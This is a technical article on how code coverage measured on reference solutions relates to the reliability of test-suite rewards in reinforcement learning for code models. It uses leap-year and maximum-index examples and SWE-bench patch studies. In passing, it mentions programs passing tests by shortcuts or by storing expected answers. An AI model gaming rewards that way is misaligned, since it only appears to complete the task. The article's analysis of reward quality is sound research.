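# Code Coverage of Reference Solutions and the Programs That Reward Test Suites Judge

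## How a test suite becomes a reward for code

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that executes while a set of tests runs. Software engineers use it as a rough gauge of how thorough their tests are, because code that never ran was not tested. It is now also used in training language models to write programs. These models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. For code, the score usually comes from a test suite, a list of inputs with the output a correct program should give for each. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such scores, recommends running the program wherever tests exist and using other signals, such as resemblance to a known solution, in a supporting role.

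Developers who train a model this way need to know how good their tests are, and coverage is one measure. To calculate it, they have to run the tests on some program, and the obvious choice is a solution they already trust. But they will use the tests to judge the model's programs, which may work quite differently from that solution.

### One training step

A task consists of a problem description in ordinary language and a test suite. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training data for the reasoning model of that name, which included 17,000 competition problems, each with its constraints, a few sample inputs and outputs, and a larger set of hidden tests for correctness and speed. Another 8,000 tasks came from real bug reports on GitHub. In these tasks, the model receives the report and the faulty code, and its repair has to pass unit tests, some or all of which the faulty code fails.

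The policy, which is the model being trained, reads the description and writes several candidate programs. The candidates differ because the model draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution. Separate software then runs every candidate on the test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal Python version of this software. It copies the candidate and the tests into a temporary directory, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail or the run exceeds three seconds.

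Write $T$ for the suite, with inputs $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and expected outputs $O_1, \dots, O_m$, and write $\text{Exec}(y, I_j)$ for the output of program $y$ on input $I_j$. The reward is then

$$R(y, T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{Exec}(y, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every } j = 1, \dots, m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, state this formula for "an assumed ideal test suite". The assumption matters because the formula measures only agreement on $m$ inputs, not correctness. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that the reward is reliable only if the suite is complete and the expected outputs are trustworthy. The details vary across real systems. Meta's open model CWM, for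 example, received 1 for success and −1 for failure, and success required passing every test within time and memory limits (*CWM*, 2025).

The step ends with the update. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes each candidate's reward, subtracts the mean reward of all candidates for the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 candidates pass, each of the four gets a value of about +1.7 and each of the other twelve about −0.6, so the update makes the model more likely to write the four programs and less likely to write the twelve. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

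Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran this loop with 64 problems per update, 16 candidates per problem and 768 updates, for a total of about 786,000 programs, far more than anyone could read. They tested whether a softer reward, the fraction of tests passed, would help on hard problems where no candidate passes everything. It mostly did not. In their main configuration, the softer reward raised the rate of success at the first attempt from 40.6 to 40.9 percent but lowered the rate of at least one success in sixteen attempts from 57.6 to 55.6 percent. They argue that a high fraction is a poor sign that a program is nearly right, since a program can pass most of the tests by a shortcut while an almost correct program fails many of them. The all-or-nothing reward is therefore the more relevant one here.

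### The reference solution and its three jobs

Developers often determine the expected outputs by running a reference solution, a program they trust to be correct, on each input and recording the results. If the task is to repair a repository, the reference solution is a reference patch.

The reference can also show that it is possible to pass the tests. Li and colleagues trained partly on a collection of LeetCode problems whose creators had run the tests against standard solutions. Xu and colleagues cut a collection of 25,433 problems to 6,318, keeping those with adequate test coverage and at least one Python solution that passes every test. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which trains a model to write tests, bases a fifth of each suite's score on the share of its tests that the reference passes.

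Finally, developers measure coverage on the reference solution because, unlike the candidate programs, it exists before training starts.

Using one program for all of this is convenient, but the checks are then not independent. A deterministic program will agree with its own recorded outputs, so the second job can reveal a crash or a timeout but never a wrong answer. If the reference is mistaken on a tested input, correct candidates fail there and candidates with the same mistake pass. Such mistakes do occur. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points to reports of wrong reference solutions in the issue tracker of a widely used benchmark project.

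A correct reference can still mislead, because its output may reflect choices that the task never asked for. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts a list. If two items have equal sort keys and the description does not say which comes first, either order is correct, but a test that copies the reference's order will reject the other. The paper notes that checking a test by running it on the reference assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour. Measuring coverage on the reference also assumes that this one program's structure is a fair guide to the structure of the programs the policy will write.

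Where no trusted solution exists, developers have to build a substitute. *X-Coder* (2026) sets each test's expected output by majority vote among several model-written solutions. On 500 tasks with known answers and 20 tests each, it reports an error rate of 5.27 percent with eight solutions voting. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single wrong expected output is enough to fail a correct program. If the errors were independent, about two-thirds of the 20-test suites would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster on hard problems, so the real share should be lower, but it will be well above 5 percent unless the clustering is extreme.

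DeepSeek used a different method for a separate set of 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public. One of its models wrote programs that generate test inputs. The developers then used correct submissions to discard invalid tests and incorrect submissions to pick out tests that catch real mistakes. The incorrect submissions gave the developers a check that a single reference solution cannot provide.

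### Statement coverage and branch coverage

Two versions of coverage matter here. *Statement coverage* counts the statements that ran, and *branch coverage* counts the outcomes of decisions, so that an `if` contributes one branch for true and one for false:

$$\text{statement coverage} = \frac{\text{statements executed at least once}}{\text{executable statements}} \qquad \text{branch coverage} = \frac{\text{branches taken at least once}}{\text{possible branches}}$$

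*NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), a system for generating tests, reports its results in these ratios, but with lines instead of statements. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines the two criteria on a flow graph, a diagram with a node for each block of code and an arrow for each possible jump. Full statement coverage means that the tests reach every node, and full branch coverage means that they follow every arrow. Tests that follow every arrow also reach every node, so branch coverage is the stricter criterion.

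Coverage.py, a measuring tool for Python, shows how the recording works. While the program runs, the Python interpreter notifies the tool of each line it executes, and the tool stores the line number. For branches it stores pairs of numbers, the line just left and the line just reached. Afterwards it works out from the program's code which lines and which jumps were possible, and divides. A short function in Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* page makes the difference plain:

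```python
def my_partial_fn(x):
    if x:
        y = 10
    return y

my_partial_fn(1)
```

The one call executes every line, so statement coverage is 100 percent. Branch coverage is 50 percent, because the condition was never false. The untested branch has a bug. When `x` is 0, the function crashes because it tries to return `y`, which was never assigned. A bare "coverage" figure may also combine the two counts. According to Coverage.py's *FAQ and other help* page, the tool's default total with branches switched on is the number of lines and branches executed divided by the number of lines and branches in all. For this file that is six out of seven, or 86 percent.

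None of these figures depends on the expected outputs. Zhu and colleagues note that testers must check a program's outputs, but that the measurement of adequacy does not depend on the result of the check. An assertion that a function returns anything at all raises coverage as much as an assertion that it returns the right answer, so *Ockhamareto* gives coverage no weight in its score. High coverage is also easy to reach. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared suites from 40 combinations of model and prompt. The median suite had 100 percent line coverage for every combination, so the measure was useless for telling them apart.

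### False acceptance and false rejection

A trainer wants a test suite to pass correct candidate programs and fail incorrect ones. A program is correct if it does what the task requires on every valid input.

| | Program passes the suite (reward 1) | Program fails the suite (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | right verdict | **false rejection** |
| **Program is incorrect** | **false acceptance** | right verdict |

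Missing tests cause false acceptance. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a contest solution that passed the whole benchmark suite but failed on one additional input. False rejection comes from tests that are wrong or too strict, like the sorting test above.

The literature has no settled names for these errors. Zhang uses "false positive" for a wrong program that passes, *CP-Agent* (2026) for a correct program that fails, and *X-Coder* for a wrong expected output. *CodeHacker* (2026) rates suites by true positive rate and true negative rate. If a positive is a correct program, the false rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the true negative rate.

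Both rates depend on the programs in the sample, and the damage also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. Suppose a suite accepts 10 percent of incorrect programs and never fails a correct one. If the policy gets a problem right 80 percent of the time, 2 of every 82 rewarded programs are wrong. If it gets the problem right 20 percent of the time, 8 of every 28 are wrong. With the same suite, more than a quarter of the reward goes to incorrect programs on the hard problem, where the model has most to learn.

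### Why a reward asks more of a suite than a benchmark does

A benchmark tests programs from a finished model, so a false acceptance adds an undeserved point to the score but does not change the model. If the errors affect all models equally, their ranking may still be correct. In training, each verdict changes the policy, which then writes the programs for the next verdict. In the run by Li and colleagues, with 3,521 training problems, each suite came up about 14 times and was run on more than 200 programs, the later ones written by a model that the suite's earlier verdicts had helped train.

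When a weak test suite accepts a wrong program, Zhang observes, it accepts that program every time. Random errors in the reward tend to cancel out over many updates, but a gap in the tests keeps rewarding the same mistake. Zhang's example is MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. How much harm this does is a question for experiment, and in Zhang's own runs with small models the average loss was slight. The policy's mistakes also change during training, so a suite that caught earlier errors may miss new ones. Xu and colleagues therefore retrain their test generator on the policy's recent failures.

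The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) preferred rule-based checks, including test cases for LeetCode problems, to a learned judge of answers, and called the approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That may well be true compared with a learned judge, but the resistance depends on the quality of the tests.

A trainer needs some assurance that a test suite will correctly judge programs nobody has written yet, and might look to coverage for it. Zhu and colleagues define a measure of test adequacy as a function $C(p, s, t)$ of a program $p$, its specification $s$ and a test set $t$. When a developer reports 95 percent coverage, $p$ is the reference solution. The reward $R(y, T)$ is for a different program, $y$, which played no part in that calculation. For example, a function that decides whether a year is a leap year can be written as a series of conditions or as a single line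 of arithmetic. If the reference solution uses the conditions, how well does its coverage indicate whether the suite will correctly judge the line of arithmetic, or a program that is wrong?

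## What a coverage score on the reference solution establishes

The leap-year function is small enough to check on every input. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2000 and 2024 were leap years, and 1900 and 2023 were not. Suppose a task asks for a function that applies this rule to any year from 1 to 4000. In that range, 1,000 years are divisible by 4, 40 by 100 and 10 by 400, so there are 1,000 − 40 + 10 = 970 leap years.

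A trainer might have either of these correct programs as the reference solution:

```python
# Reference 1
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)

# Reference 2
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    if y % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

The expression `y % 4` is the remainder after dividing `y` by 4. Reference 1 and Reference 2 return the same answer for every year.

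### One suite, two scores

The two-year suite has one test for 2024, where the function should return `True`, and one for 2023, where it should return `False`. It covers 100 percent of Reference 1, because the function body is a single statement that any test executes, and it has no `if` and so no branches to miss. On Reference 2, neither year is divisible by 400 or 100, so both tests reach the third `if`. The 2024 test then executes the `return True` below it, and the 2023 test executes the final `return False`. The suite executes 5 of 7 statements (71 percent) and takes 4 of 6 branch outcomes (67 percent).

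Coverage.py would report 2 of 2 statements for Reference 1 and 6 of 8 for Reference 2, because it also counts the `def` line, which runs when Python loads the file. The score also depends on the order of the conditions. If Reference 2 checked divisibility by 4, then by 100, then by 400, returning as soon as it had the answer, it would return at the first `if` for 2023 and at the second for 2024. The same two tests would then execute 4 of 7 statements, not counting the `def` line, and take 3 of 6 branch outcomes.

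Now suppose the policy writes this candidate:

```python
# Program A
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0
```

Program A passes the two-year suite and receives a reward of 1. It is wrong on the 30 years that are divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900 and 2100, and right on the other 3,970. A trainer who measured coverage on Reference 1 would have seen a perfect score and no sign of these errors.

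The four-year suite adds 2000 and 1900 to the original two years. It covers Reference 2 fully because each year reaches a different `return`. No smaller suite could, because each call executes only one `return`. The four-year suite also rejects Program A, which returns `True` for 1900.

However, only one of the two new tests rejects Program A. A suite with 2000, 2024 and 2023 executes 6 of 7 statements in Reference 2 and takes 5 of 6 branch outcomes. A suite with 1900, 2024 and 2023 has the same coverage. The first suite accepts Program A, which is right about 2000, and the second rejects it. So even on a fixed reference, the coverage percentage alone does not determine which wrong programs a suite accepts.

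The list of lines that did not run is more useful than the percentage. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* recommends treating a coverage criterion more as a source of hints for further tests than as a way to decide when to stop. A tester who sees that the `return False` under `y % 100 == 0` never ran knows what kind of year to try next. Without that hint, a tester drawing years at random from the range would need about 92 of them for an even chance of exposing Program A. But the hint exists only because Reference 2 gives the century rule its own lines. In *Flaws in coverage measurement*, Batchelder (2007) makes a similar point about Coverage.py, the tool he maintains. Below 100 percent it directs the tester to code that needs tests, and at 100 percent "you've run out of road". Reference 1 reaches 100 percent after one test.

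### What full coverage means

Let $p$ be the reference solution, $T$ the suite, and $E(p)$ the set of parts that the chosen measure counts, either statements or branch outcomes. Full coverage means

$$\text{for every } e \in E(p) \text{ there is some } t \in T \text{ such that running } p \text{ on } t \text{ executes } e.$$

Full coverage requires running each part of the code only once. In Reference 2, testing the year 1900 is enough to cover the `return False` that thirty years reach. One test works well there because the line always returns the same constant, but a line that calculates something can be right for one input and wrong for another.

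Weyuker (1986) kept the correctness of the program's outputs out of the definition because of a proof in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*. The paper lists properties that any sensible rule for "enough testing" should have, including monotonicity, which means that adding tests to an adequate set never makes it inadequate. It proves that a monotonic rule cannot also require correct outputs on every test, unless only correct programs can ever count as adequately tested. Suppose a test set $T$ is adequate for a program that is wrong on some input $t$. By monotonicity, $T$ with $t$ added is still adequate, which contradicts the requirement that the program be correct on every test.

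Batchelder shows how little a test with full coverage may check, using a "sorting" function that only reverses its list. His tests call it on 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 and check that the result is a list, that it has five elements and that the first is 1. All three checks pass with full coverage, although the function returns 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. A reward that compares the whole output with an expected output, as $R(y, T)$ does, mostly avoids this problem. The problem remains in repository tasks, where the tests are developer-written assertions that may check only part of the result.

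Exact comparison does not help with inputs that the suite lacks, and full coverage does not guarantee that the suite has an input of every relevant kind. Another of Batchelder's functions takes two true-or-false arguments, `a` and `b`. It sets a number `d` to 0 if `a` is true and to 2 otherwise. Then it divides 2 by `d` if `b` is true, and divides `d` by 2 otherwise. His three tests execute every line, but none sets both arguments to true, which would make the function divide by zero. Branch analysis, which Batchelder suggested could help with such cases, would not help with this one because his tests already take every branch. Path coverage, which requires every possible route through the program, could catch the error, but it soon becomes impractical. Ten independent `if` statements in a row have 1,024 routes through them, and a loop can have an unlimited number.

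Some distinctions between inputs never appear as branches in the code. Batchelder gives a function that looks up a divisor in a table with two entries, one of which is 0. A test of the nonzero entry executes every line but misses the crash that the 0 entry causes. In the leap-year case, testing 2024 alone gives Reference 1 full coverage, but a program that returns `True` for every year would pass that test and be wrong on 3,030 of the 4,000 years.

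Finally, $E(p)$ contains only parts of the reference. Weyuker remarks that knowing a program is correct does not show that anyone has tested it adequately. In ordinary testing, this is a reason not to skip tests. In training, the trainer already trusts the reference, and the program in doubt is the candidate. Full coverage therefore shows that the suite thoroughly exercises the program that was not in doubt. The trainer can infer that the suite has at least one input for each outcome of each decision that the reference makes in a form the tool can detect.

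### Decisions inside a single line

Reference 1 makes the same decisions as Reference 2, but Coverage.py does not record them. Python evaluates `and` and `or` from left to right and stops once the result is settled (short-circuit evaluation). For 2023 it stops after the first comparison, and for 2024 after the second. Neither test reaches `y % 400 == 0`, so one of the three comparisons in a function reported as fully covered never ran.

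Coverage.py records only line numbers, so it does not register a decision that begins and ends within one line. Lee reported this to the developers in *ternary ifs not taken into account by branch coverage*, with a test file that makes the same choice with an `if` statement, with a one-line conditional expression, and with `and` and `or`. Branch coverage flagged only the `if` statement as partly tested. A later comment on the report notes that Python has exposed the column position of each instruction since version 3.11, which would make a finer measurement possible. The latest release of Coverage.py, version 7.15.4, came out in August 2026, and the documentation still describes a branch as a jump from one line to another.

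The same problem occurs in Ruby. On ruby-core, a mailing list for Ruby's developers, a contributor supporting a change to Ruby's coverage tool gives the example of a function that checks whether a product is active and has images. If every test uses an inactive product, the check for images never runs, yet the tool counts the line as covered and shows no missing branch. The contributor says that many Ruby projects now require a certain level of branch coverage before they accept a change, and that the only workaround is to rewrite such expressions as separate `if` statements.

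Condition coverage addresses this by counting the true and false outcomes of each elementary comparison. Reference 1 has three comparisons and therefore six outcomes:

| Year | `y % 4 == 0` | `y % 100 != 0` | `y % 400 == 0` | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | true | true | not evaluated | `True` |
| 2023 | false | not evaluated | not evaluated | `False` |
| 1900 | true | false | false | `False` |
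| 2000 | true | false | true | `True` |

The two-year suite produces three of the six outcomes, or 50 percent, and the four-year suite produces all six. A suite needs a year of each of the four kinds in the table to reach 100 percent on Reference 1, as it does to reach full branch coverage of Reference 2. A trainer using this measure would have learned that the two-year suite was incomplete, whichever reference they had.

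The measure has to count only the comparisons that the program made. Although 2024 is not divisible by 400, Python never made that comparison, so counting it as "false" would hide part of the gap. Verifysoft's *Condition Coverage*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, gives a similar example in C, `(a || b) && (c || d)`, where `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". In two of its five tests, `c` is true but never evaluated, because `a` and `b` are both false, which already makes the whole expression false.

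A stricter variant, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires a pair of tests for each condition that differ in that condition alone and produce different results. MaskRay, in *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and compiler implementations*, explains that such pairs may not exist when one condition constrains another. The leap-year conditions constrain each other, since a year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 100 and by 4, so only four of the eight combinations of true and false can occur. The required pairs still exist: 2024 and 2023 for divisibility by 4, 2024 and 1900 for divisibility by 100, and 1900 and 2000 for divisibility by 400. Because the four-year suite contains one year for each possible combination, it correctly judges every program whose answer depends only on those three comparisons, but it can misjudge programs that also use other properties of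 the year.

Finer measurement narrows the difference between Reference 1 and Reference 2, but the score still depends on how the reference is written. A reference that only calls `calendar.isleap`, from Python's standard library, contains no comparisons to count, so it reaches 100 percent on one test under any of these measures unless the trainer measures the library too. Batchelder describes conditionals like those in `isleap` as "hidden inside functions that aren't being measured".

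### Why a score below 100 percent is ambiguous

Although full coverage can be uninformative, a low score is often a warning. But Weyuker points out that a program may contain branches that no input can reach. If a suite exercises 80 percent of the branches, the tester does not know whether more tests would help or the remaining 20 percent are unreachable. No algorithm can determine this for every program.

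A very small change to a program can make part of it unreachable. Weyuker gives two programs that compute the same function and differ in one constant. The first replaces its input $x$ by $-x$ if $x \le 1$ and by $1 - x$ otherwise. It then turns −1 into 1 and adds 1 to any other value. The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 take all four paths through this program. In the second program, the first condition is $x \le 0$. Only three paths are then possible, because the fourth would need an input that is at most 0 and whose negative is −1. The same four inputs therefore cover 75 percent of the paths instead of 100 percent, and no further test can raise the coverage.

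In training data, the usual cause of incomplete coverage is probably something more ordinary, such as a check for invalid input. Suppose Reference 2 began with two more lines that raise an error if `y` is less than 1. Weyuker holds that tests should come only from the inputs for which the specification defines an answer, and this task defines answers only for years 1 to 4000. No legitimate test could then trigger the error, so the four-year suite would cover 8 of 9 statements and 7 of 8 branch outcomes. A trainer who kept only tasks with full coverage on the reference would discard this task, whose suite rejects Program A, and keep the task with Reference 1, whose two-year suite rewards Program A.

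Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, dealt with the formal problem for a related family of measures by requiring tests to exercise only the parts of a program that can be executed, so that every program has an adequate test set, at least in principle. But with thousands of tasks, someone must either read a great deal of code to find those parts or set the threshold below 100 percent.

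### Equivalent programs, different tests

That two correct programs can demand different tests is not a defect that Weyuker hoped to repair. She made it a requirement. Among her eight axioms for program-based criteria, which judge a test set by the text of the program under test, the fifth is antiextensionality. Write $P \equiv Q$ if the programs $P$ and $Q$ give the same result on every input. The axiom then reads:

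$$\text{There are programs } P \text{ and } Q \text{ such that } P \equiv Q, \; T \text{ is adequate for } P, \text{ and } T \text{ is not adequate for } Q.$$

Reference 1, Reference 2 and the two-year suite are an instance, with statement coverage as the criterion. The axiom requires only that some such pair exists. It would be wrong to require it of every pair, because by monotonicity the union of an adequate set for $P$ and an adequate set for $Q$ is adequate for both.

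Weyuker's reason is that a program-based criterion depends mainly on the implementation, so two programs should not need the same tests just because they compute the same function. This makes sense for a programmer about to release a program. If the program has a separate rule for centuries, that rule could be wrong, and the programmer should test it even if someone else has a version without it. The next axiom is that two programs can have the same structure, differing only in constants or operators, and still need different tests. In one of her examples, the programs are identical except that the first tests whether $x$ is less than 2 and the second whether $x$ equals 100. The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 4 take both branches of the first program and only one branch of the second.

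A trainer measures coverage on the reference solution but uses the suite to judge other programs. Antiextensionality means that a suite adequate for the reference may be inadequate for a candidate, even an equivalent one. An equivalent candidate is correct, and the suite will accept it if the expected outputs are right, however little of it the tests execute. But a policy that writes this candidate is also likely to write slightly wrong versions of it, and the suite may miss those errors even if it would catch similar ones in the reference.

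### The maximum-index example

Weyuker gives an example in which this happens, using mutation adequacy, a more demanding measure than coverage. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a different constant. A suite is mutation-adequate for a program if it rejects every mutant that is not equivalent to the program. Mutation adequacy addresses the first weakness of coverage, because a suite that does not check results will not reject mutants.

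The task is to find the first position of the largest element in a list of at least two numbers. The program keeps a current best position, which starts at 1, and scans the list, updating that position whenever it finds a strictly larger element. Two versions of the program differ only in the constant that sets where the scan starts, which is 1 in one version and 2 in the other. They always return the same answer, because starting at 1 only adds a comparison of the first element with itself.

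Earlier work by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, the source of the example, had argued that four lists form a mutation-adequate suite for the version that starts at position 2: (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2), (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Now make the same change to both versions, so that the best position starts at 2 instead of 1. Both become wrong:

| List | Correct position | Mutant of the version that starts looking at 2 | Mutant of the version that starts looking at 1 |
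|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1 | **2** | **2** |

The suite rejects the mutant in the third column on the list (3, 1, 2), because that program never checks the first element and so cannot find the 3. The mutant in the fourth column does check the first element, and this otherwise pointless comparison corrects the bad starting value. It fails only when the first two elements tie for the largest, because the comparison succeeds only for a strictly larger value. None of the four lists has such a tie, unlike (2, 2, 1), the list Weyuker gives to tell the programs apart.

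Suppose a trainer's reference loop starts at position 2, and the four lists get a perfect mutation score on it, which is much stronger evidence than full coverage. The policy then writes a loop that starts at position 1, with the wrong starting value for the best position, and the suite rewards it. The mutation score was accurate, but it measured how well the suite catches small mistakes in the reference, and the policy made its mistake in a different program. Mutation testing is more demanding than coverage, but it still depends on the reference.

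### The dispute over the axioms

Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, questioned whether Weyuker's axioms were fundamental and stated precisely enough. Weyuker had found that statement and branch coverage satisfied only five of the eight axioms, while mutation adequacy satisfied all eight once she dropped its requirement of correct outputs. Zweben and Gourlay argued that more consistent definitions would simplify several of her ideas, and when they reanalysed the testing strategies on that basis, the strategies tended to do better. Weyuker rejected their arguments in a reply published with the comments.

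Zhu and colleagues describe the axioms about related programs as "rather negative", since they state only what does not follow from similarity. They also report a more practical complaint, which Hamlet raised in the same year as Zweben and Gourlay, that the axioms do not distinguish between most criteria, so it is doubtful whether they help anyone choose between them. Weyuker thought the first set insufficient and added three axioms in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* (1988). One limits the differences allowed between equivalent programs by requiring that renaming a program's variables not change which tests are adequate for it. Another requires every adequate test set to cover all the statements in the program that can be executed.

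The objections matter a good deal for the theory of testing and much less for a trainer. They concern whether antiextensionality should count as an axiom, which depends on what a good criterion ought to be like. For a trainer, it matters more that statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation adequacy all have the property, and the leap-year and maximum-index programs are enough to establish that.

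A trainer can avoid the property altogether by measuring the suite against something other than a program. Zhu and colleagues distinguish program-based criteria from specification-based ones, which take the features to test from the description of the task. The leap-year rule gives the four kinds of year, so a tester could write the four-year suite without seeing Reference 1 or Reference 2, and the suite's score would be the same with either reference. But someone has to extract the cases from a description in ordinary language, which is harder to automate than counting lines. A description also lists only the cases its author thought of, and a candidate program may treat some years as special even though neither the description nor the reference does.

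## Programs built differently from the reference

A policy that has picked up some history of the calendar might write this leap-year function:

```python
# Program B
def is_leap(y):
    if y < 1582:
        return y % 4 == 0
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

The task asks for the Gregorian rule in every year from 1 to 4000. By that rule, Program B is wrong on 12 years: 100, 200, 300, 500, 600, 700, 900, 1000, 1100, 1300, 1400 and 1500. Program B is still a sensible guess at what someone might want, because the Julian calendar had a leap year every four years until Pope Gregory XIII introduced the century rule in 1582.

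Program B passes the four-year suite. The years 2000, 1900, 2024 and 2023 all come after 1582, so none makes Program B's first condition true. The suite has full coverage of Reference 1 and Reference 2, but neither compares the year with 1582, so coverage measured on them cannot show that the tests skip one side of that comparison in Program B. It would take 231 randomly drawn years to have an even chance of exposing Program B, compared with 92 for Program A.

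The same suite executes 2 of Program B's 3 statements and covers 1 of its 2 branch outcomes, so a trainer who looked at these figures would see the gap immediately.

Program B is an honest attempt at the task, unlike a program that stores the expected answers. Honest attempts can also use a different algorithm, leave out a change that the reference makes elsewhere in a project, or take too long to run.

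### Another algorithm

This leap-year function is correct and has little in common with either reference:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 25 == 0:
        return y % 16 == 0
    return y % 4 == 0
```

A year divisible by both 25 and 16 is divisible by 400, so the first `return` gives the right answer for every century. It is also right for a year like 2025, which is divisible by 25 but not by 4, and so not by 16. A year not divisible by 25 cannot be a century, so it is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4.

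Suppose the policy writes 8 where it should write 16. The program then returns `True` for every year divisible by 200 and is wrong on ten years: 200, 600, 1000 and so on up to 3800. The four-year suite accepts it because the faulty line runs only on 1900 and 2000 and is right on both, since 2000 is divisible by 8 and 1900 is not. Measuring the candidate's coverage does not reveal the error, because 1900 and 2000 take one branch and 2023 and 2024 take the other, which gives 100 percent coverage.

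So a mistake can be in code that the tests never run, as in Program B, or in code that they run only with inputs that don't expose it. Both kinds of mistake occur in repairs to real software.

### Accepted repairs in real projects

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects. Each comes with a reference patch and tests written by the project's developers, much like the GitHub tasks in DeepSeek's training data. Three automated tools produced 877 patches that passed these tests, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) looked for differences between those patches and the reference patches.

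The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers modified when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's other tests, 68 of the 877 accepted patches (7.8 percent) failed. They also built PatchDiff, which finds functions that lead to the changed code and has a language model write tests for them. PatchDiff keeps a test if it passes 20 times out of 20 under one of the two patches and fails at least once under the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 percent).

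The researchers read 77 of the 260 and sorted them by what caused the difference:

| Difference from the reference patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Makes the same change in a different way | 36 |
| Makes an additional change | 21 |
| Has no change in common with it | 16 |
| Lacks one of its changes | 4 |

They judged 22 of the 77 patches certainly incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the bug reports did not specify the intended behaviour. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 8 (36.4 percent) were wrong because of a faulty additional change, the mistake in Program B. Additional changes may not be riskier than other differences from the reference. If all 8 are among the 21 patches in the table's second row, 38 percent of that group were certainly incorrect, compared with 25 percent of the rest. With so few patches, the difference could be chance.

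Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11 percent of all accepted patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31 percent. Later work sometimes wrongly quotes the 29.6 percent as an error rate.

One of the incorrect patches, for the algebra library SymPy (issue 20801), tries to catch an exception by a name that the file does not define. Python looks up that name only when an exception reaches the `except` clause, which never happened in the tests. Measuring coverage on the candidate patch would have shown that this line never ran.

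Coverage would probably not have helped with another SymPy patch (issue 22714). With automatic evaluation off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error about imaginary ones. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The accepted patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so it also allows points with imaginary coordinates. The example in the bug report already takes the new branch, but the suite doesn't test an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off.

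Wang and colleagues also tried Pynguin and CoverUp, two existing test generators that aim to cover as much code as possible. They ran both on the repositories with the reference patch applied, for the 133 accepted patches whose projects used a recent enough version of Python. Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of these patches and CoverUp for 40, and none of the tests distinguished an accepted patch from its reference. PatchDiff produced distinguishing tests for 56.

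### A change that is missing

In Django, a web framework, the function `escape()` replaces special characters in text with codes that are safe to put in a web page. `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, has to reverse those codes first. Issue 11276 asked for a different code format. The reference patch changes `escape()` and updates `urlize()` to match. A patch by the agent Trae changes only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still reverses the old format. Trae's patch passed because the developers' test checks the output of `escape()` and never runs the updated part of `urlize()`.

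The tests ran the one function that Trae changed, so coverage of its patch shows no problem, but coverage of the reference patch would show that the change to `urlize()` never ran. For Program B, coverage of the candidate reveals more than coverage of the reference, because the fault is in code that only the candidate has.

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the Django case to introduce a method for finding such gaps. They make altered copies of the reference patch, called mutants, some with fixed rules (such as replacing `>` with `>=`) and some with a language model, and run the existing tests on each one. For 385 of the 500 tasks (77 percent), at least one mutant passed. A language model then writes tests that the reference passes and the mutant fails. For Django issue 11276, the mutant had a different `urlize()`, and the resulting test runs a web address through both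 functions. Trae's patch also fails this test.

The method produced 1,014 usable tests for 211 tasks. Li and colleagues then ran the enlarged suites on existing patches from ten leading agents on the benchmark's public ranking, and the agents' success rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. They read 66 of the 329 newly rejected patches and judged them wrong, though one case was doubtful.

On these 211 tasks, the original tests executed only 40.8 percent of the lines and 41.7 percent of the branches in the patched code. A trainer would have noticed many of these tasks by measuring coverage on the reference. Even with the added tests, the figures were only 51.6 and 51.2 percent.

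The researchers also read 77 tasks to see why altered copies had passed:

- In 43 tasks, the tests tried too few kinds of input.
- In 15, they never took a path that the patch changes.
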